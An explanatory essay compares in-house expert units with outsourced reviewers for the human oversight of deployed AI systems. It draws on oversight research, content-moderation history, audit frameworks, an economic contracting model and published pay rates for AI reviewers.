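# Who should oversee deployed AI systems: in-house experts or outsourced reviewers

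## What overseeing a deployed AI system involves and who can be given the work

Human oversight of an AI system after its release involves watching what the system does, judging its behaviour, correcting it, and checking that all of this is done well. A chatbot that answers health questions needs oversight, as does software that scores job applicants or reads brain scans. Testing before release never finds every fault, and some faults appear only when people use the product in ways nobody planned for. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They stress the word "deliberate". Somebody has to assign people to the work, train them and give them a place in an organisation.

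People disagree about who should oversee a deployed AI system. The developer, the company that builds the system, can employ reviewers itself or pay a vendor, an outside firm, to supply them. A reviewer here is anyone who judges the outputs or actions of a system in use, regardless of employer. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system in its own work, can appoint its own staff, and independent outsiders can examine the system without answering to the developer's management. Framing the choice as one between in-house experts and outsourced annotators, as people often do, combines several separate questions and treats annotation as oversight, though they are different jobs.

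### Five tasks

Overseeing a deployed AI system involves five tasks: choosing what to look at, judging it, escalating it, correcting the system and auditing the process. In an invented example, a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a chatbot whether she can use ibuprofen every day for a bad back. The chatbot replies, politely and fluently, that ibuprofen at the packet dose is safe for most adults. The reply is dangerous for her because ibuprofen can raise the lithium in her blood to a toxic level.

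Someone first has to notice the reply among all the others. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), and the worrying ones can be very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a reviewer who read 10,000 messages at random would expect to find one. Automated detectors therefore screen messages first, and OpenAI accepts that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag harmless conversations. In the lithium case, an engineer at the developer never reads the ibuprofen reply, but she determines whether anyone else will by choosing what the detector picks out. She has set it to pick out chats that mention two medicines, so it puts the reply in a queue.

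A reviewer at a vendor judges the chatbot's reply. She works from written guidelines and has no medical training. The reply is courteous, answers the question, and breaks none of her rules, but she notices that it ignores the lithium and cannot tell whether that matters. So she escalates the case, which means passing it to someone with more knowledge or more power to act. Her team lead forwards it to a pharmacist on the developer's staff, who sees the danger at once but has no authority to change the chatbot and so passes the case to a safety manager.

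That afternoon the safety manager corrects the system. She orders a rule that makes the chatbot warn anyone who mentions lithium and a painkiller of this type, and she asks the engineers to address drug interactions when they next retrain the model. A month later an independent evaluator audits the process. He draws 500 medication replies that the vendor's reviewers had marked acceptable and asks two pharmacists to check them. They find six more errors of the same sort. The guidelines didn't cover drug interactions, so the developer adds a section on them.

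OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company oversees conversations about violence. Classifiers, blocklists and other tools flag a conversation. Trained reviewers then read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and dismiss it, act on it or escalate it. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible threat to others. Users can appeal, and the company revises its models, detection methods and escalation criteria as it learns.

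The immediate correction in this chain mostly affects the user. A ban removes an account but doesn't change the model, so somebody still has to check whether the model itself answered badly. Appeals also reveal mainly one kind of mistake, because users whom OpenAI bans unfairly have every reason to complain, but nobody appeals when a reviewer dismisses a real threat. To find those missed threats, someone has to go back over dismissed cases, as the evaluator did with the 500 replies.

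### Employment, expertise and authority

The six people who handled the lithium reply can't sensibly be classed together as either in-house experts or outsourced reviewers. It is better to ask who employs each person, what that person knows, and what that person may change. The answers vary independently, as three typical arrangements show.

| Reviewer | Employer | Knowledge | What the reviewer may change |
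|---|---|---|---|
| Outside doctor who rates health answers | A clinic; the developer pays for the ratings | Medicine | Nothing in the system; the developer's researchers decide what to do with the ratings |
| Generalist on the developer's payroll | The developer | The developer's usage rules | User accounts, which the generalist may suspend |
| Vendor's team lead | The vendor | The client's guidelines and the mistakes reviewers often make | Other reviewers' verdicts and the order of the queue |

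OpenAI works with more than 260 outside physicians in 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their feedback becomes rubrics, or scoring guides, that the company's researchers use to measure the model. The physicians say what a good answer looks like, but OpenAI keeps control of the model. *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small OpenAI team that reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. OpenAI trains these reviewers on its usage policies and authorises them to ban accounts, a power over users that the physicians don't get from rating answers.

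In-house staff are not necessarily experts either. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about 500 generalist "AI tutors", a third of its data annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The company's email told them that their "employment with xAI" would end and that it wanted more specialist tutors instead. They had categorised and contextualised raw data for training the Grok chatbot, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. Both outlets rely on Business Insider's reporting, and the tutors were annotators rather than overseers.

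### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

The changes a reviewer may make also depend on how closely the reviewer works with individual cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the AI system's task from the oversight around it, which they divide into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch individual outputs and override or halt them before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people follow the system's behaviour across many cases and retrain it, redesign it or change how staff use it. In compliance oversight, people enforce regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the developer retrain a model.

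Their hypothetical hiring example makes the division clearer. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcription less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language isn't English, so a good candidate with a cheap microphone may receive a low score.

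The hiring manager provides real-time oversight. A warning tool shows her the sound quality and the rate of transcription errors, and if she distrusts a score, she can ignore it and assess the applicant herself. A technician provides systemic oversight, using a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures. He can warn the others or stop the scoring module. A compliance officer decides whether the problems the manager and technician report are fairness problems. She can also stop the module and suggest a remedy, and each layer of oversight reports to the others.

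The hiring manager, who sees the applicant, therefore has the least power over the software and can rescue only individual candidates. The technician can stop the scoring for everybody, but he works from group figures, which may never show a fault that affects only a few people. Catching such faults depends heavily on whether the manager has time to report them, and Gaube and colleagues list the shortage of time and the number of applicants among the risks of the arrangement. When they filled in their planning template for this case, they also found a risk that, with two designated overseers, neither may take responsibility.

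The layers are roles, and one person can fill more than one. The hiring manager both uses the scores and oversees them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a conflict in this position. A manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates may also have to guard against unfairness, and these duties conflict if the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

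The two papers share some contributors but define oversight differently. Sterz and colleagues exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when the overseer also does that work. Gaube and colleagues include much of it in the systemic layer of oversight. The wider definition suits chatbots better because a chatbot's reply usually reaches the user within seconds, before any reviewer could read it, so most of what people can do is prevent future bad replies.

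### Four conditions for effective oversight

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Sterz and colleagues examine when such oversight is effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to do that.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The amount needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that staff can disregard its recommendations and report faults to the provider. The paper warns against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control, such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace ignores.

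Epistemic access means that the overseer understands well enough what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it. Severe sleep deprivation destroys it, and tedium can too, since someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles while nothing happens will eventually drift off. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. The paper's extreme counterexample is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

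An overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, each to a degree that suits the context. On this account, the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, and fitting intentions make that person effective. A company therefore cannot fairly blame a reviewer for harm the reviewer had no means of preventing. These conditions are demanding. Sterz and colleagues reach them by argument, drawing on psychology, law and philosophy, and leave open how much of each is enough for a given job.

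None of these requirements is about who employs the reviewer. The vendor's reviewer in the lithium case meant well and, we can assume, was alert, but she lacked medical knowledge and had no control over the chatbot. Moving her to the developer's payroll would not by itself have given her either. Employment matters indirectly, because whoever runs the workplace sets the hours, the pace and the information that reviewers can see. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) notes that poor working conditions can wear down an overseer's motivation and attention.

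Epistemic access also includes more than professional expertise. Ditz and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who are trained in the field where the system works, from people trained to detect AI failures. In a hospital, doctors might judge individual outputs while someone else monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate. A pharmacist who knows that lithium and ibuprofen interact may not know that a model tends to lose track of facts a user gave twenty messages earlier.

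Domain experts may also find the new role awkward. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Although the participants knew the subject, they did not know how to oversee the grader, and they wanted a clearer account of their responsibilities and more insight into how the system reached its grades. Four workshops are too few to establish how common that reaction is, and whether experts catch more errors is a separate question.

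### How annotation differs from oversight

An annotator follows set instructions to label or rate data or model outputs, usually so that a developer can train or test a model. The result is a dataset, and usually no user is waiting for it. An overseer judges a system that people are using now, and that judgment ought to lead to some action, such as a warning or a halt. Annotators can do excellent work with no power beyond assigning labels, but an overseer with only that power lacks causal power and is, in Sterz and colleagues' terms, ineffective.

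In practice the two jobs overlap. The answers to privacy questions that accompany Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explain what human reviewers do with chats with the Gemini chatbot. The reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, oversee the live product by assessing whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful. They also do annotation by suggesting better replies, which Google uses to improve its models. Google has people review chats for safety and for breaches of its rules as well. Its settings partly separate these purposes. If a user turns off "Keep Activity" and sends no feedback, Google does not use their future chats to improve its models, but human reviewers may still read them to protect Google, its users and the public.

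More than 170 clinicians helped with the mental health work that OpenAI reported in October 2025. They wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of model responses or advised on the approach, and OpenAI did the retraining. Their inter-rater agreement, which is how often reviewers of the same case reach the same verdict, ranged from 71 to 77 per cent. In oversight, a disputed case can go to someone with the authority to settle it, but a developer that uses verdicts as training data has to settle disagreements before training, or one clinician's opinion may shape the replies that everyone receives.

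Using a verdict twice saves work, since the reviewer has already read the chat, but it also makes a mistake more harmful. If the vendor's reviewer had marked the ibuprofen reply as good, one dangerous answer would have gone uncaught. If the developer had then trained the chatbot on her verdict, it might have given the same answer more readily to the next person on lithium, and a detector trained on the same verdicts might have learned not to flag it.

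## The case for an in-house expert unit

An in-house unit is a team employed by the company that builds or runs an AI system, with the permanent job of overseeing it. Its advocates mainly argue that reviewers who know the product can recognise failures the guidelines don't cover, and that reviewers who work near the engineers can explain to them what went wrong. Economists add that an outside contractor has an incentive to save money on whatever the contract leaves out, because it keeps the savings as profit.

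### Knowledge of the product

Hamel Husain, an engineer who advises companies on evaluating AI products, thinks outsourcing error analysis is usually a mistake. Error analysis means reading traces, records of how a system handled particular requests, and identifying the kinds of failure they contain. In *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?* Husain treats this work as annotation. It is also systemic oversight, as Gaube and colleagues define it, when the traces come from a product in use and the findings lead to repairs.

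A main concern about outsourcing is that it separates the people who see a failure from the people who could learn from it. Suppose a vendor marks a chatbot's reply about ibuprofen "incomplete" in a spreadsheet. The engineers learn very little from that word. A pharmacist on the product team who had read that reply and a dozen like it could tell them that the chatbot forgets a user's existing medicines whenever the user asks about a new one.

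Husain also thinks an expert knows more than she can put in a rubric. She may discover that she expects a warning only when she reads a reply that lacks one. He says reviewers without her training, including a company's own developers and IT staff, tend to label superficially. Outside annotators who lack shared context may also create more disagreements than they settle, although he admits that in-house teams find agreement hard too.

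He therefore advises most teams to appoint one internal domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", who has the last word on quality. If the work needs several people, they should draft pass/fail definitions with examples, label the same traces separately, discuss their disagreements and revise the definitions until they agree consistently. He recommends measuring agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

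κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most replies are fine. If two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 90, their raw agreement is 90 per cent. But two people who each passed 90 per cent of replies at random would agree 82 per cent of the time, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

An expert does not need to read everything. Husain would prefer that she study 100 varied traces closely than label thousands in a hurry. This works well for common failures, since a random sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one example of a fault that affects 3 per cent of conversations. The chance falls to about 1 per cent for a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, so the unit would still need detectors for rare faults.

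Husain accepts using vendors for mechanical checks, such as whether a string of digits is a phone number, and for work like translation that needs skill but little knowledge of the product. He also accepts outside experts who act as the company's own experts. AnkiHub, for instance, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate systems that look up medical content and answer from it, and Husain does not count this as outsourcing. His argument is more about expertise and closeness to the product than about who employs the reviewers. He bases his advice on practice and offers no measured comparison of in-house and outsourced teams on the same traces.

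### The precedent of content moderation

Social media companies have already outsourced human review on an enormous scale. Content moderators, who decide which posts may stay online, mostly judge what people write rather than what an AI system does, but their working arrangements are the nearest large precedent for reviewing chatbot conversations. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a study for New York University's Stern business school, called for an end to outsourcing content moderation.

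Facebook's first moderators were employees. In about 2009, a team of 12 worked from a single page of rules. Most were recent graduates and understood the posts of a user base that was largely students and recent graduates. By 2010, there were more complaints than the team could handle. Dave Willner, a member of that team, told Barrett that the move to vendors was "strictly a business-ops decision" based on cost and flexibility. Ten years later, about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, the overwhelming majority of them through vendors.

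Barrett argues that this arrangement made moderation peripheral to the company, so executives paid too little attention to it. During the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, Facebook had at most a few Burmese-speaking moderators, who worked for outside firms in other countries, and it was slow to heed warnings from local groups. Barrett also found that vendors gave moderators poor psychological care, though he accepts that the work would be harmful whoever employed them. He argues that chaotic vendor workplaces led to worse decisions.

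Valera Zaicev's account is the best evidence for that last claim. He moderated Russian-language material in Dublin for the vendor CPL. In his first year he sat in Facebook's own building, reviewed 60 to 80 items a day and could consult Facebook employees who knew the region. CPL then moved him to its own site two miles away and raised his target to 350 a day. He says his new supervisors did not know the slurs, political tensions or terrorist organisations of the former Soviet republics. He thinks the quality of his decisions fell and that moderators under such pressure tended to leave up posts they should have removed.

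This is one man's recollection, and he was considering a lawsuit against both companies. It is still revealing because CPL employed him in both buildings, but his workload and his access to people who knew the subject differed between them. Barrett reads the story as a glimpse of direct employment, but it equally suggests that a vendor's staff can do careful work if the client seats them beside its experts and gives them time.

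Barrett also describes how vendors measured quality. Facebook generally set a target of 98 per cent accuracy, and the vendors' auditors counted a correct removal as an error if the moderator had picked the wrong reason from a long menu. Moderators contested these marks so often that they had a phrase for it, "getting your points back". Clifford Jeudy, who worked for the vendor Cognizant in Florida, estimates that he had two-thirds of his supposed errors overturned. A score that unstable is a poor measure of whether the platform is safe, yet two of the Dublin moderators say they lost their jobs when theirs fell to the mid-90s.

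Facebook's vice president for outsourcing, Arun Chandra, replied that large firms routinely contract out work outside their core expertise, and that vendors provided language skills and round-the-clock coverage. Barrett answers that moderation is part of Facebook's core business and that the company could place its own moderators in offices around the world. He points out that when Covid closed the vendors' sites in March 2020, Mark Zuckerberg gave the most sensitive material, including posts about suicide and child exploitation, to full-time employees.

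Barrett supports some outside contracts. At the time, Facebook paid more than 60 news and fact-checking organisations to assess whether posts were true, and he wanted more of this. Reporters at one of them, PolitiFact, usually spent a day or two on each check, and Facebook had no say in their verdicts. These fact-checkers had the expertise, time and independence that moderators at vendors mostly lacked.

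The platforms did not adopt Barrett's central proposal. Facebook kept its vendors and tried to improve them through independent audits and new standards for supporting moderators, but it would not discuss the audits' early findings. It also says it arranged for more than 100 Burmese-language moderators to be hired. Barrett later repeated his demand in an essay, *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House*. By then he had also filed an affidavit in a Nairobi case against Facebook, at the request of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

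### A five-stage internal audit

Reading traces and flagged conversations shows how a system behaves, but a unit also has to examine how the company built it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposes a procedure for employees to follow, called SMACTR after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper gives this work to employees because companies protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets, so outside auditors can often do little more than send inputs to a model and study the outputs.

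The paper follows an imaginary consultancy, Company X, through two projects. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other is software that screens for child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for, whom it might harm and how similar products have turned out. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The worst outcome for the booth seems to be an annoyed customer, while for the screening tool it is that a child dies or the authorities split up a family for no good reason.

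During the mapping stage, they record who built which part, interview the engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail. The booth now looks more likely to cause harm, because it may exclude autistic people and others whose expressions differ from what the software recognises as a smile.

During artifact collection, the auditors check for a model card, which describes a model's performance and intended uses, and a datasheet, which describes where its data came from. They may make the product team write any missing documents. The datasheet for the booth shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in its data belong to people aged 45 or under.

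During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail. They feed it awkward inputs based on their list of failures, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity. The tests show that the booth works worse for some under-represented groups. For the screening tool, the auditors vary the profiles to see whether the model associates race or poverty with abuse.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. Company X might retrain the booth's model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until a customer opts in. It might stall or cancel the screening tool. The auditors put all the documents in a design history file so someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

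Most of SMACTR happens before launch, so it largely prepares for ongoing oversight, though Raji and colleagues also recommend adversarial tests on products already in use. After release, reviewers can check conversations against the failure list, and the pharmacist can add drug interactions to it when the lithium case turns up. But both of the paper's cases are invented, so they show how an audit would run but provide no evidence that audited products do less harm.

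### Why a contractor may cut too much

A developer can specify in a vendor's contract how many conversations to review and what accuracy score to reach, but it can't easily specify that a reviewer should wonder about a detail such as a mention of lithium. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem. It examines when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should contract the service out, if no contract can fully describe the quality it wants. With a complete contract, the choice would not matter, because the government could demand the same result from its own staff or a contractor.

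In the model, whoever runs the service can invest effort in two things. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improving quality adds *β(i)*, after deducting the cost of the improvement. The contract can cover neither investment. The total gain to both sides is:

c(e) − b(e) − e + β(i) − i

Ownership determines who may approve a change. A contractor controls the facility, so he can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the saving while the government bears the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement he has to negotiate, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. He therefore chooses his efforts to maximise:

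c(e) − e + ½β(i) − i

The damage *b(e)* does not appear in that expression, which is why he cuts too much.

An employee needs permission for either kind of change, so damage to quality counts in the bargaining. But he receives at most half of any gain, and less if the employer could use his idea without him. The model represents this with λ, the share of the gain that depends on keeping this particular employee. He maximises:

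(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

If λ is 1, he is irreplaceable and gets half. If λ is close to 0, he gets almost nothing and has little reason to cut costs or improve quality.

Hart and colleagues wrote about public services, so applying their model to AI oversight is an extrapolation. The numbers here are invented. Suppose effort e on cutting costs saves 8√e thousand dollars, for example through shorter reading times and cheaper reviewers, and each dollar saved destroys 75 cents' worth of quality. Effort i on improvement, such as writing better guidelines on drug interactions, adds 8√i thousand dollars' worth of quality.

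| Thousands of dollars | Best possible | Vendor | Employee, hard to replace (λ = 1) | Employee, easier to replace (λ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Costs saved | 8 | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Quality lost | 6 | 24 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Effort on improving quality | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Quality gained | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Total gain | 17 | 4 | 12.75 | 7.4 |

The vendor spends 16 to save 32, for a net gain of 16. The developer loses 24 in quality, so the cuts leave the two 8 worse off combined. Both employees do better overall, even though they cut costs much less than would be ideal and do too little to improve quality.

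This result depends on the assumption that each dollar saved destroys 75 cents of quality. If it destroys only 25 cents, the vendor produces a total gain of 20, compared with 18.75 for the hard-to-replace employee and 10.9 for the other. At 50 cents, the vendor's total is 12, between the employees' 15 and 8.75. In the model, contractors are always cheaper than employees, but their quality may be higher or lower.

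The case for an in-house unit is therefore strongest where a contract can't describe much of what makes a review valuable, as with medical advice. It is weakest for checks that a rule captures almost completely, and Husain, who argues from practice rather than theory, also lets vendors do those. His point about unwritten knowledge fits the model too, because an expert who has that knowledge is hard to replace and so has a stronger incentive to make improvements.

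The basic model assumes that the government cares about everyone's welfare and so takes every loss of quality into account, but a developer may not. The woman on lithium bears most of the harm from a bad reply, and a developer that loses little by it could order its own unit to make the same cuts a vendor would. Employing the reviewers helps only to the extent that the law, its reputation or its own principles make the developer care about that harm. The basic model also leaves out competition. Hart and colleagues note that private suppliers would have the right incentives if buyers could judge quality themselves and easily switch suppliers, so a developer that rechecks a vendor's verdicts and can switch to another vendor is in a better position than the table suggests.

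### Who would work in the unit

Husain, Barrett, and Raji and colleagues each describe part of an in-house unit. Their proposals and the tasks in the lithium case together suggest about six roles, though one person at a small company might fill several.

The unit needs a head with the power to change or stop the system. Barrett wanted each platform to appoint a senior official in charge of both the rules and their enforcement, and the safety manager did this job for the chatbot. Domain experts report to the head, one for each serious field of use, since a pharmacist can't judge legal advice. Each expert defines what counts as a failure in her field, regularly reads a sample of conversations and decides disputed cases.

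An engineer sets the detectors, draws the random samples and builds the tools for reading them. Generalist reviewers take the flagged conversations, decide the clear cases and escalate the rest. They need to know the users' languages and something about the local context, so Barrett would base many of them in or near the countries whose posts they review. A specialist in how models fail looks for faults that a doctor or lawyer wouldn't think of.

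An auditor keeps the failure list and the design history file, and rechecks cases that reviewers dismissed. This is the one job that should stay separate even in a small unit, because people are poor at finding their own mistakes.

### Moves at xAI and Meta

Two AI companies have recently tried to get more expertise from their own staff. Both wanted it mainly for training models, so neither case is direct evidence about oversight.

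When xAI dismissed its generalist tutors in September 2025, it said it would "immediately" expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including medicine, finance and safety, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). The generalists were already on xAI's payroll, so the company was replacing generalists with specialists, not bringing outsourced work in-house. The expansion may not have gone to plan. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports a later hiring freeze, but it is a brief item from a little-known outlet and needs confirmation.

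Meta went further in March 2026, when it created a unit called Applied AI, and the following month it began drafting strong software engineers into it. *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team*, a Reuters report in The Standard, quotes an internal memo in which Maher Saba wrote that "the transfers aren't optional". Saba said the unit's purpose was to build tools and evaluations for AI agents, which would eventually do most of the company's product work while employees monitored them.

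About 6,500 engineers and product managers joined Meta's new AI unit to write coding puzzles and problems for training models, according to News Ghana's *Meta's New AI Unit Nears Revolt Over Forced Transfers*, which summarises reporting by Wired and Business Insider. Several called the work soul-crushing. LatestLY's *Meta Layoffs* describes staff who expected to tag images and correct chatbot replies. In a leaked recording, Zuckerberg said that employees were far more capable than contract workers and that using them could be "a very big advantage", though he called this a hypothesis.

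By June the unit was close to revolt. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious", and Zuckerberg conceded in a memo that the company had made mistakes. Nobody has published a comparison of the engineers' data with a vendor's, so Zuckerberg's hypothesis remains untested. The episode does show that a company can hire people with the right knowledge and still give them little reason to use it well. That would be a serious fault in an oversight unit, because boredom and resentment undermine the self-control and fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require.

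### Employees who share the company's outlook

Critics of in-house units say that employees come to see things as their employer does. Raji and colleagues accept much of this. They write that internal auditors necessarily share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the organisation's reputation.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If the pharmacist spends a year in meetings where colleagues explain that users abandon a chatbot that keeps warning them, she may start to pass replies she would have failed in her first week. The drift is harder to notice with Husain's single decision-maker, because no one else's verdict counts. A larger team may not notice either, because kappa stays high if everyone's standards slip together.

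A vendor that wants its contract renewed also has reasons to please the client. Sarah Roberts, a scholar of content moderation, told Barrett that outsourcing gives companies "plausible deniability" about a vital function. An in-house unit can at least take precautions, such as mixing old cases into the queue without telling the reviewers and checking whether the verdicts change. Raji and colleagues want independent domain experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, and auditors to leave documents that outsiders can check.

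They also point out that aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals use internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks. The objection is therefore a good reason not to let a unit certify its own work, but a weaker one for taking daily reviewing away from people who know the product.

### The cost and scarcity of experts

Careful review is expensive. If each moderator met Zaicev's later target of 350 items a day, 100 moderators could clear a daily queue of 35,000. At the 70 or so a day that he managed beside Facebook's experts, the same queue would need 500 moderators, and any rise in pay would add to the cost. Doubling the number of moderators, as Barrett recommended, would only reduce the load in such a queue from 350 items each to 175.

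Barrett thought Facebook, which made a profit of $18.5 billion in 2019, could afford it. Most companies that run AI systems can't, and Husain's approach is more realistic for them. Reading 100 traces at six minutes each takes an expert about ten hours, and he suggests that even one hour of thinking aloud over a handful of them can reveal a good deal. But sampling mainly improves the system for future users. It doesn't help someone who is in danger now and whose conversation is not in the sample, so a unit still needs people to read what the detectors flag.

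Money doesn't solve every shortage either. In 2020 Facebook's moderators understood more than 50 languages, while the platform supported over 100. Experts overseeing a chatbot need professional knowledge as well as the user's language, and they often need to be available at any hour. A developer that wanted a Burmese-speaking psychiatrist on duty at 3 a.m. would struggle to find one, and she would have too few conversations to review each week to fill her shifts.

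## The case for outsourced reviewers

The main economic argument for outsourced reviewers is that vendors can pool demand from several clients. One developer could never keep a psychiatrist who reads Burmese and works at 3 a.m. busy all week, but a vendor might if ten clients each bought a few hours. Vendors also recruit quickly in many countries, and a client can stop buying when it needs fewer people.

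Most published evidence on vendors is about annotators who help train and test models, so the pay and prices below are a guide to what similar people might cost as reviewers of a deployed system.

### Outsourcing firms, task platforms and marketplaces

Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, employs shift workers at its offices in Nairobi. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes the routine of Grace, a pseudonym for a Kenyan who helped train Meta's AI systems. She checked in at the office with a biometric scan at 10 p.m. and worked until 6 a.m. Meta assigned her tasks through its own software and tracked her productivity, while Sama recorded her attendance. Her salary was 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $230 before tax.

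Sama's *In-House vs Outsourcing Data Annotation for ML* describes a quality-control process in which software does most of the labelling and people validate the results. Sama also says managed services like its own train a dedicated team in the client's field. It says annotators on crowdsourcing platforms often lack expertise and the data lacks quality control. Sama competes with those platforms, so this is partly a sales pitch.

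Workers for Outlier, a task platform owned by the data company Scale AI, are independent contractors who work at home and take tasks from an online queue. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. They described an on-screen timer that limits how long each task can take. On some projects, workers who go over the limit earn a reduced rate for a while and then nothing. Software also checks the work. It flagged two problems in one teacher's document, and the teacher, who could find only one before time ran out, faced no pay for the task. An anonymous reviewer on Glassdoor says that Outlier also grades tasks and blocks people who score badly, but that is weak evidence on its own.

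Mercor runs a marketplace that places professionals with AI companies as contractors. Its *Economics and Finance Experts* describes the process for investment bankers. An applicant sends a résumé and takes an interview with an AI system, which together take about 20 minutes. Mercor verifies the applicant's background and adds them to a pool. When a project needs a banker, Mercor invites suitable people from the pool to a listing that names the rate, hours and client. The index to Mercor's documents for workers also mentions skills assessments, paid work trials and checks of credentials and criminal records.

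Mercor's contractors earn an hourly rate. Under Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, they run an app that records their time and may take a few screenshots an hour. If the work is poor, a project lead explains what is wrong and the contractor tries again. Mercor may end the assignment if the second attempt is no better, but it still pays for the hours worked.

How reviewers are paid can affect how carefully they review. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a user's lithium matters and spends 20 minutes looking it up. An hourly contract pays her for that time. If she works against Outlier's timer she may lose money, and on a salary with a productivity target she falls behind. Paying by the task suits checks that take a predictable time. Paying by the hour suits doubtful cases better, although the client also pays for dawdling.

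Screenshots show that a person is at the keyboard, but not whether the person is thinking. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that Mercor has caught contractors using AI to critique the AI. In an oversight job, this would defeat much of the purpose, since the second model might miss the same things as the first.

A client also needs to know who its reviewers are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Outlier pays according to local custom, so someone in a poorer country can earn much more through a European account. The client then has a reviewer whose location and qualifications nobody has really checked.

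### What reviewers earn and what clients pay

The highest pay rate in the table below is about 300 times the lowest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the top rates, which recruiters offer to scarce specialists. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, collects Mercor's advertised rates for doctors and lawyers. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* recruits English-speaking generalists at the lower end of the range. UNC Charlotte's *Content Reviewer*, a listing on the university's jobs site, describes the job closest to oversight, in which freelancers rate the results of search engines that people already use.

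| Worker | US dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sama employee in Nairobi | About 1.33, assuming a 40-hour week | Arends |
| Rater of search results | About 14 | UNC Charlotte |
| English-speaking generalist on Outlier | Up to 15 | Outlier |
| Average AI trainer, by Mercor's compilation of salary data | 31 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyer on Mercor | 60 to 150 | Dagens PS |
| Doctor on Mercor | 110 to 250 | Dagens PS |
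| Specialist in condensed matter physics | 170 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorney | Up to 400 | PYMNTS |

These are mostly advertised rates, and people can earn less. AlgorithmWatch interviewed a man in Brighton who started at Outlier on $15 an hour. He averaged about $11.25 over 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Mercor's figures for its average pay also vary. Its home page lists $90 an hour, while Dagens PS found $111 on the company's page for experts and about $125 in an interview with its chief executive, Brendan Foody.

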